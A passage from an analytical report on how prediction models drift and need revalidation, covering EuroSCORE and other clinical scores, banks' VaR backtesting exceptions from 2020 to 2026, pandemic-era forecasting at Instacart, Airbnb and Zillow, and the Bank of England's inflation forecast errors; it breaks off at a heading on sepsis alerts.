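Davis and colleagues thought a fixed annual update schedule did not suit their results and recommended responding to periods of rapid drift. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) announced a system built by Davis and others to do this. It compares predictions with outcomes as they become known, raises an alert when the two diverge, and identifies which data to use for an update. According to the announcement, repairs on a fixed schedule are inefficient and sometimes detrimental.

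Swaminathan and colleagues have a more basic objection to what they call reflexive recalibration, adjusting a model mathematically without considering why it is wrong. They imagine a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery, fitted at Hospital A. Hospital B finds that the predictions are wrong for its patients, because pathologists at the two hospitals assess tumours differently, and adjusts the model. If Hospital A's approach is the usual one, other hospitals would do better with the original model than with the adjusted one. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's approach, the original will soon be better there too.

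Their review of real cases includes a prostate cancer calculator that underestimated risk in later groups of patients. By then, doctors were taking 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, and pathologists had changed how they graded tumours. A recorded family history also meant something different, because staff in the research study behind the calculator recorded it for everyone, while doctors in ordinary practice may write it down only when a relative had an aggressive cancer. A hospital that knows about these differences can judge whether the calculator suits its own records without first collecting hundreds of outcomes.

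The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Swaminathan and colleagues mostly discuss models used in a new place, while Jenkins and colleagues mostly discuss models that become outdated where they are already in use. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked for the cause, and they acknowledge that a partial explanation may have to be enough. For EuroSCORE, the main cause was known and likely to last, since surgeons were not going to return to the methods of 1995. Keogh's article recorded signs of overprediction as early as 2003, so waiting for a fuller explanation would only have prolonged the error.

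In the kidney example, by contrast, the fall from 30% to 10% came from treatment that the score itself had prompted, so a quick adjustment would have taken that treatment away from the patients who needed it. Before adjusting a score, a hospital therefore needs to know at least whether the change could have come from doctors' responses to the score or from a new way of recording data. If neither is likely, it seems better to adjust the intercept promptly and investigate afterwards.

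### How long a validation lasts

Van Calster and colleagues argue that prediction models are "never truly validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. They describe a test of 104 cardiovascular models on new patients, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Only about a third of that drop occurred because the new patients were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

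Taken literally, the claim applies to any measurement of a changing world, and the paper accepts that good results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring. But the word "validated" mattered in practice. One of Keogh's reasons for keeping EuroSCORE in 2006, despite signs of overprediction, was that it was the only validated European model.

How long a test result stays useful depends on what was tested. EuroSCORE kept its ability to rank patients throughout the ten years of British and Irish data, and the kidney models kept theirs for nine years. Test results for their predicted probabilities went out of date much sooner. If EuroSCORE had been perfectly calibrated when tested, a drift of 7% a year would have made its predictions about 20% too high after two and a half years.

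Nashef, Sharples and colleagues fitted the replacement, EuroSCORE II, to 22,381 patients who had surgery in 2010. The original score had an equally good AUROC when its predictions were 2.7 times too high, so the new score's steady AUROC of about 0.8 does not show that the drift was corrected. Iacobescu, Lunguleac and colleagues (2026) suggest that it does in *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) found that EuroSCORE II consistently overestimated mortality for all major types of heart operation in the Netherlands, and the studies that Iacobescu and colleagues reviewed found that its predictions were too high in some populations and too low in others. The same is true of the main American score, although its developers update it regularly from a large registry. Updating a score with data from one population does not make it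 correct for another. Researchers have recently developed a EuroSCORE 3, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.

Few hospitals can check a score's probabilities on their own quickly enough to keep up with drift. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such a check needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the rarer outcome, in this case death. At a mortality of 2.8%, a hospital that performs 1,000 heart operations a year would take three and a half to seven years to record that many deaths. In that time, at EuroSCORE's rate of drift, the ratio of observed to expected deaths would fall by 23% to 40%. All the heart units in Great Britain and Ireland together recorded as many deaths in six to twelve weeks.

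## Bank risk models in March 2020 and since

A bank learns within a day whether its loss exceeded its value at risk (VaR), while a heart unit can wait years for enough deaths to check its risk score. When markets crashed at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the largest US banks averaged more of these excess losses, called exceptions, in one quarter than a correct model would have in two years. The crash was the first severe test of the rules that regulators had tightened after 2008. Regulators attributed the exceptions to the market rather than the models and removed most of them from the count.

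### Fifty-seven exceptions in one quarter

Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, examined confidential data from nine systemically important US banks. These banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. Over the quarter's 62 trading days, a correct model would average about 0.6. If exceptions were independent, a correct model would have six or more in about one of every 26,000 such quarters.

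The losses on those days totaled $6.3 billion and came from many markets. Credit trading, such as trading in corporate bonds, contributed to 50 of the exceptions, and interest-rate trading contributed to 32. The interest-rate losses came early in the crash, before the losses on shares.

Many prices moved further in a day than they had in the 2007–2009 crisis. The VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect US shares to be, rose by 24.9 points on 12 March 2020. In 2007–2009, it rose by more than 7.0 points on only 1% of days. The S&P 500 share index fell by 12% on its worst day of 2020, whereas it fell by more than 6% on only 1% of days in 2007–2009. This comparison somewhat overstates how extreme 2020 was, because it compares the worst day of 2020 with a level exceeded on about seven days in the earlier period. Gold and some securities backed by credit card debt and commercial mortgages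 moved less than on the comparable days of 2007–2009.

Some market moves in the crash were also larger than in the harshest scenario that the Federal Reserve had published on 6 February for its yearly stress tests. In that scenario, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.6 percentage points. The actual yield fell by 1.34 points between its high and low of the quarter. The extra yield on five-year municipal bonds rose by 2.15 points, compared with 0.28 in the scenario. For insurance against corporate default, the scenario was harsher than what happened.

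Stressed VaR, which then almost always used data from 2008, could not reduce the number of exceptions because the backtest compares losses only with ordinary VaR.

### From a temporary cap to a permanent exclusion

In the earlier stressed VaR example, the bank's required capital rose to $427 million when its ordinary VaR doubled. Six exceptions would raise the multiplier to 3.5 and the requirement to $498 million. Abboud and colleagues estimate that, without relief, higher multipliers would have added $3.3 billion to the capital that US banks needed for trading risk, or 9% of the resulting total.

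In March and April 2020, US regulators let certain banks keep their 31 December 2019 multiplier until 30 September, according to the OCC's *Market Risk* (2020). Meanwhile, they asked banks what had caused their exceptions, and eventually excluded every exception from 6 to 27 March. They kept the exceptions outside those dates because most came from month-end valuation changes or from risks particular to one bank.

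The United Kingdom achieved a similar result by a different method. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) allowed banks to offset a higher multiplier by reducing the extra capital they held for risks their VaR models left out.

### Would other models have done better?

Abboud and colleagues tested GARCH and historical simulation models on the same quarter to find out whether the banks' models were to blame. They used indices of US shares, US government bonds and corporate bonds, and a portfolio divided equally among the three. The table gives the number of exceptions.

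| Model | Shares | Government bonds | Corporate bonds | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, refitted daily | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, refitted every two weeks | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| GARCH, parameters frozen in 2019 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| GARCH, frozen parameters and data a week old | 8 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Historical simulation | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, data a week old | 10 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

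The best benchmark model had 6 exceptions on the equal mix, and the banks averaged 6.3 on far more complicated portfolios. Abboud and colleagues attribute most of the exceptions to the market, because unusually poor bank models should have had many more exceptions than the best benchmark.

Their other evidence is that the GARCH model's parameters changed. The weight on the latest surprise rose from 0.29, when they fitted the model to the year up to 6 March, to 0.39, when they fitted it to the year up to 28 March. The weight on the previous day's variance hardly moved, from 0.59 to 0.60, but the sum of the two weights, which determines how fast a shock fades, rose from 0.87 to almost 1. Suppose a portfolio's daily results normally have a standard deviation of $1 million, and it loses $5 million in a day. With the earlier parameters, the model estimates a standard deviation of $2.8 million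 for the next day, falling to $1.7 million over the following two weeks. With the later parameters, the estimate is $3.2 million and stays there. A model fitted before the crash would therefore have greatly underestimated how long the turbulence would last.

These results support the verdict, though less firmly than the totals suggest. The rise from 0.29 to 0.39 is about as large as the standard error of the second estimate, so it is weak evidence on its own. Freezing the parameters added three exceptions on the equal mix but only one on each of the separate indices. The mix also had more exceptions than any of its parts under five of the six models. A likely reason is that government bonds, which usually gain when shares fall and had kept the mix stable in the past, did not reliably offset share losses in March.

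The banks also had an advantage over the benchmarks, because their VaRs included a cushion. O'Brien and Szerszen had found that banks' VaRs were too large in normal times, and Abboud and colleagues accept that this may have reduced the number of exceptions in March. A slow model with a large cushion could have as few exceptions as a fast model without one. Abboud and colleagues also cite Anderson and Mawhirter, who found that the VaR models of individual trading desks were slow to respond to new information during the crash, so the models probably did cause some of the exceptions.

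### What a backtest is worth without its worst days

Even a poor VaR model rarely has exceptions when markets are calm. If regulators cancel exceptions whenever markets are volatile, the backtest counts failures only on days when models are unlikely to fail. The 16 trading days from 6 to 27 March made up about 6% of a 250-day backtest, but they could reveal more about a model than the rest of the year. A bank whose seven exceptions all fell in those three weeks had the same final count as a bank with none.

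The benchmark test does not resolve this objection, because it shows only that the banks' forecasts were about as good as those of other models, not that they were good enough. If every available model underestimates losses in a crash, banks need more capital to cover the error, which is one purpose of the multiplier. The exclusion also applied to all banks, although some of their models could have done much worse than the benchmark even with an average of 6.3 exceptions. And the rules have no matching provision to adjust a bank's good record when it results from unusually calm markets.

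### The danger of raising capital requirements in a crisis

Regulators had a practical reason to counter procyclical capital rules, which demand more capital in bad times and less in good times. A bank that faces a higher requirement during a crash can raise new capital, which is expensive when investors are frightened, or hold fewer risky assets. If many banks choose to shrink, their sales can add to the feedback loop that Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand modelled. Banks may also lend less, or stop standing ready to buy from and sell to clients (market-making). Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in May 2020 that the relief was meant to let banks "expand their balance sheets" to support households and businesses.

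The danger was real, but the multiplier probably contributed little to it. The $3.3 billion was spread over many banks. In June 2026, JPMorgan Chase alone had about $323 billion of Tier 1 capital, a core measure of a bank's ability to absorb losses. Abboud and colleagues also found that the largest banks made money from trading in March 2020, because income from new trades exceeded the losses on existing positions, so trading had not drained their capital. But regulators could not know in the middle of March how the month would end, and acting early had little downside.

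Procyclicality is a better reason for temporarily capping the multiplier than for permanently excluding the March exceptions. The cap was enough by itself to stop the multiplier from raising required capital until the end of September. The exceptions would have stayed in the 250-day count until about March 2021, so multipliers would have risen in the autumn without further action. Regulators could have extended the cap and left the exceptions in the count. Required capital would have been the same as under the exclusion, and the backtest would still have included the banks' results from the crash.

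The Basel Committee's newer trading rules address part of the problem by basing the main modelled requirement on expected shortfall under stressed conditions only, so it should rise less when markets become volatile. But the rules still check models with a VaR backtest, and the multiplier applied to the requirement rises from 1.5 to 2 as exceptions accumulate. A trading desk with too many exceptions can also lose permission to use its own model and have to use a more conservative standard formula. Supervisors may waive both penalties in a crisis, so they will again have to choose between keeping capital requirements steady and keeping the test complete.

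### Exceptions from 2022 to 2026

*US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic* counts 207 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020 across all US banks that report backtests. If the sample was close to the 32 banking groups then subject to the rule, the average was about 6.5 per group, much the same as at the nine largest. According to the article's Japanese edition, *米銀、パンデミック以降で最も多くのVAR超過を記録*, the highest total between then and 2025 came in the second quarter of 2022, when central banks were raising interest rates quickly. *JP Morgan’s VAR multiplier increases following Q2 breach* reports that JPMorgan Chase's multiplier rose to 3.85 that quarter. A multiplier of 3.85 corresponds to nine exceptions, one short of the red zone.

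In August 2024 share prices fell sharply around the world. Even so, *Goldman chalks up highest VAR breach since pandemic* found only nine exceptions at 34 banks in that quarter, while correct models would have produced about 22. The VaRs were too cautious for most banks on most days, as they had been before 2007. But one of Goldman Sachs's two exceptions was a loss of 258% of its VaR.

The tariffs that President Trump announced on 2 April 2025 produced 34 exceptions in the second quarter, the most since the pandemic began. Assuming a similar number of banks, that is about one and a half times as many as correct models would have had, compared with about ten times in early 2020. European banks had exceptions too. *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* reports that BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank each had two that month, bringing Deutsche Bank's count to four. One more would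 have raised its multiplier.

JPMorgan Chase passed that limit with two exceptions in each of three consecutive quarters, and the sixth exception raised its multiplier to 3.5. This added $4.1 billion to its market risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to calculate required capital (*Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs*). At the basic ratio of 8%, the bank would need about $330 million more capital. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* overstates the increase as "billions more".

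The penalty depended on the number of exceptions, not their size. JPMorgan Chase lost about $620 million on its six exception days, based on the sum of Global Trading's figures for the three quarters. Goldman Sachs had lost $687 million in two days (Global Trading, *Goldman lost $687m on two days during August turmoil*), but its multiplier stayed at 3.

Markets seemed quiet again in the fourth quarter of 2025, when only three US banks had an exception, according to *Goldman tripped up by VAR in Q4*. War in the Middle East disrupted markets in early 2026. Walker (2026) reports in *Wall Street giants rack up VAR breaches* that Goldman Sachs had three exceptions in the first quarter, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had two each. Goldman Sachs had also had two in the spring of 2025 and one in the autumn, making six in about a year, and its multiplier went above 3 for the first time in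 more than a decade.

JPMorgan Chase, by contrast, disclosed that its multiplier was back at 3 by the end of March 2026, despite the two new exceptions. Its exceptions from late 2024 and early 2025 had by then dropped out of the 250-day count. A multiplier can therefore fall without any improvement in the model. The bank had no exceptions in the second quarter.

By then VaRs themselves had risen. The combined VaR for share trading at the eight largest US banks averaged $669.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, the highest since late 2020, according to *Equity VAR at top US banks hits highest level since 2020*. Buttle (2026) reports in *Bank of America, Goldman hit with higher VAR capital multipliers* that exceptions at US banks still more than doubled in the third quarter.

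These later cases weaken the objection that regulators cancel exceptions whenever conditions change, because multipliers rose during the interest-rate increases of 2022, after the tariffs of 2025 and during the turmoil of 2026. The 2020 exclusion was a special allowance for an extreme event, as the Basel Committee had intended in 1996. The objection still holds in a narrower form, because the count omits the most extreme event of the period.

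### Exceptions and record revenue together

Banks often had exceptions in quarters when their trading revenue reached a record. Global Trading reports that US banks' trading revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, when Goldman Sachs had its three exceptions, its share traders brought in $5.3 billion, $1 billion more than their previous record, according to City AM's *Goldman Sachs beats trading haul record by $1bn after Iran volatility*. The Star's *Goldman tops stock-trading records with US$7.4bil* (2026) reports that they brought in $7.42 billion the next quarter.

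Revenue and exceptions can rise together because the backtest covers only part of what a trading desk does. It calculates how much the positions a bank held at the close of one day would have gained or lost by the next close if the bank had not traded. It leaves out fees, interest and any profit from new trades. Suppose a bank holds $1 billion of bonds overnight with a VaR of $20 million, and the bonds fall by 3%. The $30 million loss exceeds the VaR, so it is an exception. If frightened clients trade $10 billion of bonds with the bank that day and it earns 0.4% on each trade, it makes $40 million and ends the day $10 million ahead.

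Goldman Sachs's exceptions of $153 million and $142 million in the spring of 2025 were losses that exclude new trades, while the bank's average daily revenue of $119 million includes them. Global Trading overlooked this difference when it argued that only a highly skewed pattern of results, with a few huge losses and many large gains, could reconcile the figures. Because the revenue includes new trades and the losses do not, the figures can be consistent without such a pattern.

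Volatile markets tend to increase both numbers. Clients trade more and pay more to do so, while the positions a bank must hold to serve them can lose value quickly. investingLive (2026) cites a Reuters report that Goldman Sachs's interest-rate desk lost money late in the first quarter of 2026 on positions it had to hold as a market maker, although the bank's share traders had their best quarter up to then.

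A bank can therefore have an exception on a day when it makes money, and it can report a profitable quarter even though its VaR was wrong. Income from new trades made the 2020 exceptions harmless, but regulators cannot count on it to cover the losses in every crisis. Like the accuracy of VaR, that income depends on the kind of crisis. Abboud and colleagues note that trading volumes rose in March 2020, whereas in 2008 they dried up and banks suffered large trading losses.

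In its 2026 disclosures, JPMorgan Chase expects one exception in 100 days if current price changes are consistent with those in its 12 months of historical data, and warns that the number can differ if volatility does. There is therefore no fixed period for which a good backtest remains valid. Goldman Sachs had one exception in the second half of 2025 and three in the first three months of 2026.

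## Demand, house-price and inflation forecasts, 2020–2024

US regulators excused most of the banks' exceptions of March 2020 because they attributed them to the market rather than the models. Retailers, travel companies and central banks could defend their own forecasts in much the same way, since nobody could have fitted a model to a pandemic that had not happened. That defence excuses them for not foreseeing the break, but not for being slow to notice that a model had stopped working or for failing to limit the losses while it was wrong.

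### Groceries in spring 2020

Instacart is a North American grocery delivery company whose workers, called shoppers, collect customers' orders from ordinary stores. It does not control what is on the shelves, so it uses a model to estimate the chance that a shopper will find each product in each store. If the chance is low, the app suggests that the customer choose a replacement in advance.

In mid-March 2020, customers began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and other staples, and stores ran out. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the accuracy Instacart measured for its model, which predicts whether shoppers will find an item, fell from 93% to 61%. Engineers could check the predictions quickly because shoppers mark items as found or not found. They retrained the model on at most ten days of data instead of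 several weeks, updated its predictions every hour instead of every three, and retuned its settings. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%.

A company can also change how it uses a model's predictions until the model is refitted. Instacart explains that its app offers a product only if the estimated chance of finding it is above a threshold. If shoppers find products with an estimated chance of 80% only half the time, refitting the model takes many new observations, but staff can raise the threshold at once, for a single region or type of product if necessary. The app then also hides some products that are on the shelf. Banks did something similar with loans. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Data Science, Quarantined*, JPMorgan Chase began to require a credit score of 700 and a 20% deposit for new mortgages.

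Retailers' sales records had also become misleading. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma point out in *Post-script*, a review of retail forecasting, that a store records zero sales both when it is closed and when a product has sold out. A model that treats either zero as a lack of demand will order too little. One manager told MIT Sloan Management Review that their company's automated models "didn't handle eight weeks of zeros very well". Many companies suspended such models and used moving averages or the previous day's shipments instead. The clothing maker Hanesbrands began checking unusual results from its more than 100,000 demand models at least weekly instead of monthly.

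Fildes and colleagues thought the key question was which changes would last. Early in the pandemic, stores sold far more olive oil during promotions than usual, probably because people were hoarding, and that was unlikely to happen again. Demand for face masks also jumped, but seemed likely to stay higher for years. Sales figures from the first few weeks could not show which increase would last.

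### How quickly a model should forget

Instacart cut its data to ten days, choosing a model that reacts quickly over one that gives steady estimates. Banks face the same choice when they set the window for historical simulation. Suppose shoppers look for one product in one store four times a day and normally find it 90% of the time. The model estimates the chance of finding it as the share of successful searches over the last ten or forty days. A shortage then reduces the true chance to 50%. The table shows the average estimate for each window.

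| Days since the shortage began | True chance | Ten-day window | Forty-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 20, if the shortage continues | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 20, if the shortage ended on day 10 | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The short window catches up in ten days and the long one in forty. But in calm times the ten-day estimate varies more by chance, because it is based on only 40 searches. If the app warns customers whenever the estimate is below 85%, it will warn them needlessly about 10% of the time with the short window and less than 2% of the time with the long one.

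The short window also makes a temporary shortage look permanent. If the shortage ends on day 10, the ten-day estimate is 50% just as the true chance returns to 90%, while the forty-day estimate is 80%. Ten days later, the short window no longer includes the shortage, so the error does Instacart little harm, because its predictions are mostly about the next few hours or days. A retailer that used the day-10 estimate to plan the next six months would be affected for much longer. A short window is therefore safer for near-term forecasts than for long-term ones.

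Instacart later built a model that combines data from several time windows. The first part estimates the usual chance of finding a product from 7 to 180 days of data, going back only as far as needed for a large enough sample. A second part adjusts that estimate using data from the past half day to 30 days. A third uses the latest reports from shoppers and retailers, but only for the roughly 1% of items with a report in the past ten hours. The model can therefore update quickly for popular products while keeping a stable average for rarely bought ones. This reduces the trade-off between reacting quickly and avoiding noise, but the model still cannot predict on day 10 of a shortage whether it will last.

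### Bookings and travel dates at Airbnb

The home-rental platform Airbnb records revenue when guests travel, not when they book. To forecast revenue, it needs to predict how many bookings guests will make and how far ahead they will book. In *What COVID did to our forecasting models*, Katz, who leads data science for Airbnb's finance team, describes how the time between booking and travel changed in 2020.

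Suppose Airbnb knows that guests will make 1,000 bookings next month. The shares in this example are invented.

| When guests travel | Usual share of bookings | Share after the break | Trips the old model predicts | Actual trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same month | 30% | 60% | 300 | 600 |
| Following two months | 40% | 30% | 400 | 300 |
| Later | 30% | 10% | 300 | 100 |

The number of bookings is exactly right, but the old model predicts half the actual number of trips for the same month and three times the actual number for the distant future. If trips are worth about the same, the revenue forecasts are wrong by about the same proportions. Forecasting was harder in reality because the number of bookings also swung widely and guests cancelled more often.

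Airbnb's old models predicted trips more or less directly, which worked while how far ahead people booked was stable. During the pandemic, a reopening brought a rush of bookings for the following week, and a new variant of the virus stopped last-minute bookings while people kept booking trips further in the future. The old models could not separate these changes in timing from changes in the number of bookings.

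Katz's team therefore split the forecast in two:

trips in a future period = number of bookings × share of bookings for that period.

The shares must add up to 100% and none can be negative, so the team built a model called B-DARMA that forecasts them together. When a revenue forecast fails, staff can now see whether the number or the timing was wrong.

The new model still needed a way to handle sudden breaks. The team first tried marking the pandemic months as exceptional, with a separate adjustment for that period. This fitted past data well but forecast badly, because each lockdown, reopening and variant had a different effect. The next version estimates which shares gain and which lose, how large the shift is, and how far it has progressed. The progress at time t follows an S-shaped curve,

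g(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the midpoint of the change and k is its speed. The curve rises from 0 to 1, abruptly if k is large and gradually if it is small, so the model can project a change that is only half complete.

In a test on data from July 2020 to March 2021, this version reduced the error in the shares by 24% or 31% (Katz gives both figures). Its 80% prediction ranges contained the outcome about 80% of the time, compared with 54% for the model without the curve. But it needed several months of data from after the break, so it could not have improved the forecasts of March 2020.

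By late 2021, the number of bookings had largely recovered, but the change in their timing persisted. Katz's team compared the full set of shares with those of January 2019 by adding up the size of the change in each one. In four large US cities, this total jumped in 2020 and had fallen only partway back by the end of 2022, especially for international guests. The number of bookings alone would therefore have suggested that the break was over, while forecasts that assumed a return to the old pattern would have stayed wrong.

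### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow, a US property website, launched Zillow Offers, a service that bought homes based on forecasts of their resale price, then renovated and resold them. If Zillow forecast too high a price and bid accordingly, it owned a home worth less than it had paid.

Zillow announced the end of the service on 2 November 2021. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet finished buying, and planned to cut about a quarter of its workforce (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so the write-down was about $31,000 per home bought. That is roughly 8% of the average price,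 about $400,000, of the 7,000 or so homes that Zillow was reportedly offering to investors for $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow found it too hard to forecast them more than six months ahead, and its home-buying business needed too much capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Fortune (2021) reported that two weeks earlier, when Zillow paused its purchases, it had blamed a shortage of workers to renovate the homes. The two explanations are compatible, because a renovation backlog delays sales and the company then needs to forecast prices further ahead.

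A slowdown across the whole housing market would push Zillow's pricing errors in the same direction, and the market did slow in 2021. Fortune reports that sales of homes priced below $250,000 were level with the previous year in May 2021 but 23% down in September. Unpredictable prices alone do not explain why Zillow overpaid on so many homes at once, because if the errors on different homes were independent, gains on some would offset losses on others.

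Adverse selection could have had the same effect without any change in the market. If half of Zillow's offers were 5% too high and half were 5% too low, its valuations would be right on average. But owners know things about their homes that are missing from the model's data, so those with high offers would accept and those with low offers would refuse. Zillow would then overpay for nearly every home it bought. Or Zillow may have bid above its own valuations to grow faster. The number of homes it bought would fit either that explanation or a model that overestimated prices.

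To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need the model's valuation, Zillow's offer and the eventual sale price of each home, including homes whose owners refused the offer. Deliberate overbidding would appear as offers above the valuations. Adverse selection would appear as valuations that were accurate overall but too high for the homes Zillow bought. A market slowdown would appear as valuations that were too high from a certain date, whether or not Zillow bought the home. The published totals do not allow this comparison, and more than one explanation may be true. Rising prices can also hide overpayment, because a home bought for 5% too much still sells without a loss if prices rise by 5% before the sale.

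Zillow was buying homes three times as fast as it was selling them, so it made most of its purchases before it knew how the earlier ones had turned out. A rule tying new purchases to completed sales would have reduced the losses under any of these explanations.

### Inflation forecasts at the Bank of England

The Bank of England sets interest rates to keep inflation close to 2%. Interest rates take time to affect prices, so the Bank relies on forecasts for the next three years. Inflation began to rise quickly in 2021 and peaked at 11.1% in October 2022, far above what the Bank had predicted. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

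*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's errors with those of other central banks. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, of one-year-ahead inflation forecasts. The last row gives the error of the average UK inflation forecast from a panel of outside economists.

| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
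|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| Outside economists (UK) | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

The Bank's typical error was about seven times as large after spring 2021 as before the pandemic, but it was in the middle of the group. Differences between countries are hard to interpret because the rise in energy prices hit some economies harder than others. Outside economists are a fairer comparison, since they were forecasting the same inflation rate. Their errors were almost the same size as the Bank's, and the two had a correlation of 0.97.

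Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable. Between the start of 2021 and the summer of 2022, the world price of oil rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, and the UK price of gas to more than six times. Financial markets and outside experts had generally not predicted these shocks. But forecasters who share methods and assumptions will also make similar errors, and Bernanke accepted that any faults in the Bank's methods may have been common to all central banks. The comparison with other forecasters shows that the Bank did no worse than its peers, but it does not show that the errors were unavoidable.

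Long-run averages are a poor guide to how the Bank's inflation forecasts performed when inflation was high. Bank economists Kanngiesser and Willems found the forecasts unbiased, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found them accurate relative to common benchmarks. A University of Liverpool analysis also ranked them first over 15 years, but third in the two years of high inflation, behind a model that included international data.

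### Noticing that inflation had changed

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. A year-ahead forecast takes a year to check, but a forecast for the next quarter takes only a few months. They found that successive short-range forecasts erred in the same direction by growing amounts, a sign of a new trend.

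Suppose a model keeps predicting 2% while inflation rises to 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% in successive quarters. Forecasters often add the latest error to the model's next forecast, which is called intercept correction. Here they would predict 3% when inflation is 4%, and 4% when it is 5%, always one point too low. If they instead treat the first two errors as the start of a trend, they predict 5% and then 6%, both correct. Castle and colleagues recommend treating the errors as a trend.

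The approach overshoots when the trend ends. If inflation then falls from 6% to 5%, the trend forecast of 7% is two points too high, while the intercept correction's forecast of 6% is one point too high. Castle, quoted in INET Oxford's announcement of the results, said the forecasts are very accurate except immediately after each shift. The researchers already knew what inflation had done when they tested their method, and accuracy one quarter ahead is less useful to a central bank than accuracy one or two years ahead. Their evidence shows that the Bank could have noticed the change sooner, but not that it could have predicted the peak a year in advance.

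Bernanke found that the Bank's staff started each forecast from the previous one and made small changes, a practice he calls incrementalism, which may have slowed the Bank down. They also used judgement to correct the models, which can hide the need to replace them. David Hendry and John Muellbauer add, in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review*, that many economic models pull every forecast back towards an old average. Their example is the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which predicted a recovery in productivity growth for a decade while that growth stayed low. A version of such a model that adapts to shifts reduced the typical error by 75%.

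### What published scenarios can do

The Bank's main forecast depends on assumptions taken from outside, such as market expectations of interest rates and the government's announced policies. In February 2021 the Bank assumed the government's scheme to pay furloughed workers would end, although most people expected an extension. The government extended the scheme soon afterwards, and unemployment was lower than forecast.

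Bernanke recommended that the Bank regularly prepare alternative scenarios and publish some of them with its main forecast. A scenario might show what would happen if energy prices rose sharply and how the Bank would adjust interest rates. Officials could plan for such a rise without having to predict it, and the public would see that the main forecast was only one possibility.

Scenarios can also help to explain past errors. Suppose the Bank forecast inflation of 2% and it turned out to be 9%. Staff could rerun the forecast with actual energy prices. If the rerun gives 6%, the Bank's failure to foresee energy prices accounts for four points of the error, and the other three come from the model, the staff's judgement or other assumptions. Bernanke found that the Bank's software was too outdated and unwieldy to produce many such analyses.

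Bernanke also recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, which show a range of likely outcomes around each forecast. The Bank based the width of the range on its forecast errors since 2004, gave less weight to those of 2020, and then adjusted the result using judgement. Past errors cannot show how wide the range should be if the economy has since changed, and Bernanke found little analysis behind the adjustments.

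Hendry and Muellbauer object that scenarios from a bad model are "worse than useless". If a change in interest rates alters how people behave, the model's equations no longer hold, as Lucas argued in 1976. Hendry and Muellbauer want the Bank of England to test whether its equations stayed stable through past policy changes before it publishes scenarios. Bernanke advised repairing the software and models first and changing communications cautiously, so he disagrees with them less than it seems. The Bank of England (2024) committed to act on all 12 of his recommendations.

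### How much the surprise excuses

Nobody could have known when the pandemic would start or that energy prices would rise so far. The defence therefore seems sound for Instacart's predictions in mid-March 2020 and for much of the error in the Bank's early-2021 inflation forecasts. It is weaker for Zillow, which made its worst purchases about 18 months into the pandemic, after prices had soared.

The defence also becomes weaker as outcomes come in. At Instacart, shoppers' reports revealed the problem almost immediately. At Zillow, where outcomes took months, purchases in the third quarter of 2021 added an average of about $100 million a month to the write-down. The longer an organisation has to wait for outcomes, the more it needs limits that take effect before it notices a problem. Such limits cost money in normal times, because a company that caps its purchases earns less while prices are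 rising.

Accuracy during one shock was also poor evidence of accuracy during the next. In the first year of the pandemic, the Bank's inflation forecasts had a typical error of about one percentage point, even though its economic output forecasts failed badly in the same months. That year tested the inflation forecasts against lockdowns, but not against the reopening and the energy shock that followed.

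## Hospital prediction models, 2020–2026

The pandemic also changed who was in hospital. By 2020 many hospitals ran prediction models in their electronic patient record systems, and at least one widely used model was producing far more alerts within weeks of the first COVID-19 cases. A jump in alerts is easy to see, but checking whether the predictions have become less accurate takes longer because doctors may not confirm a diagnosis until days or weeks later.

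### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

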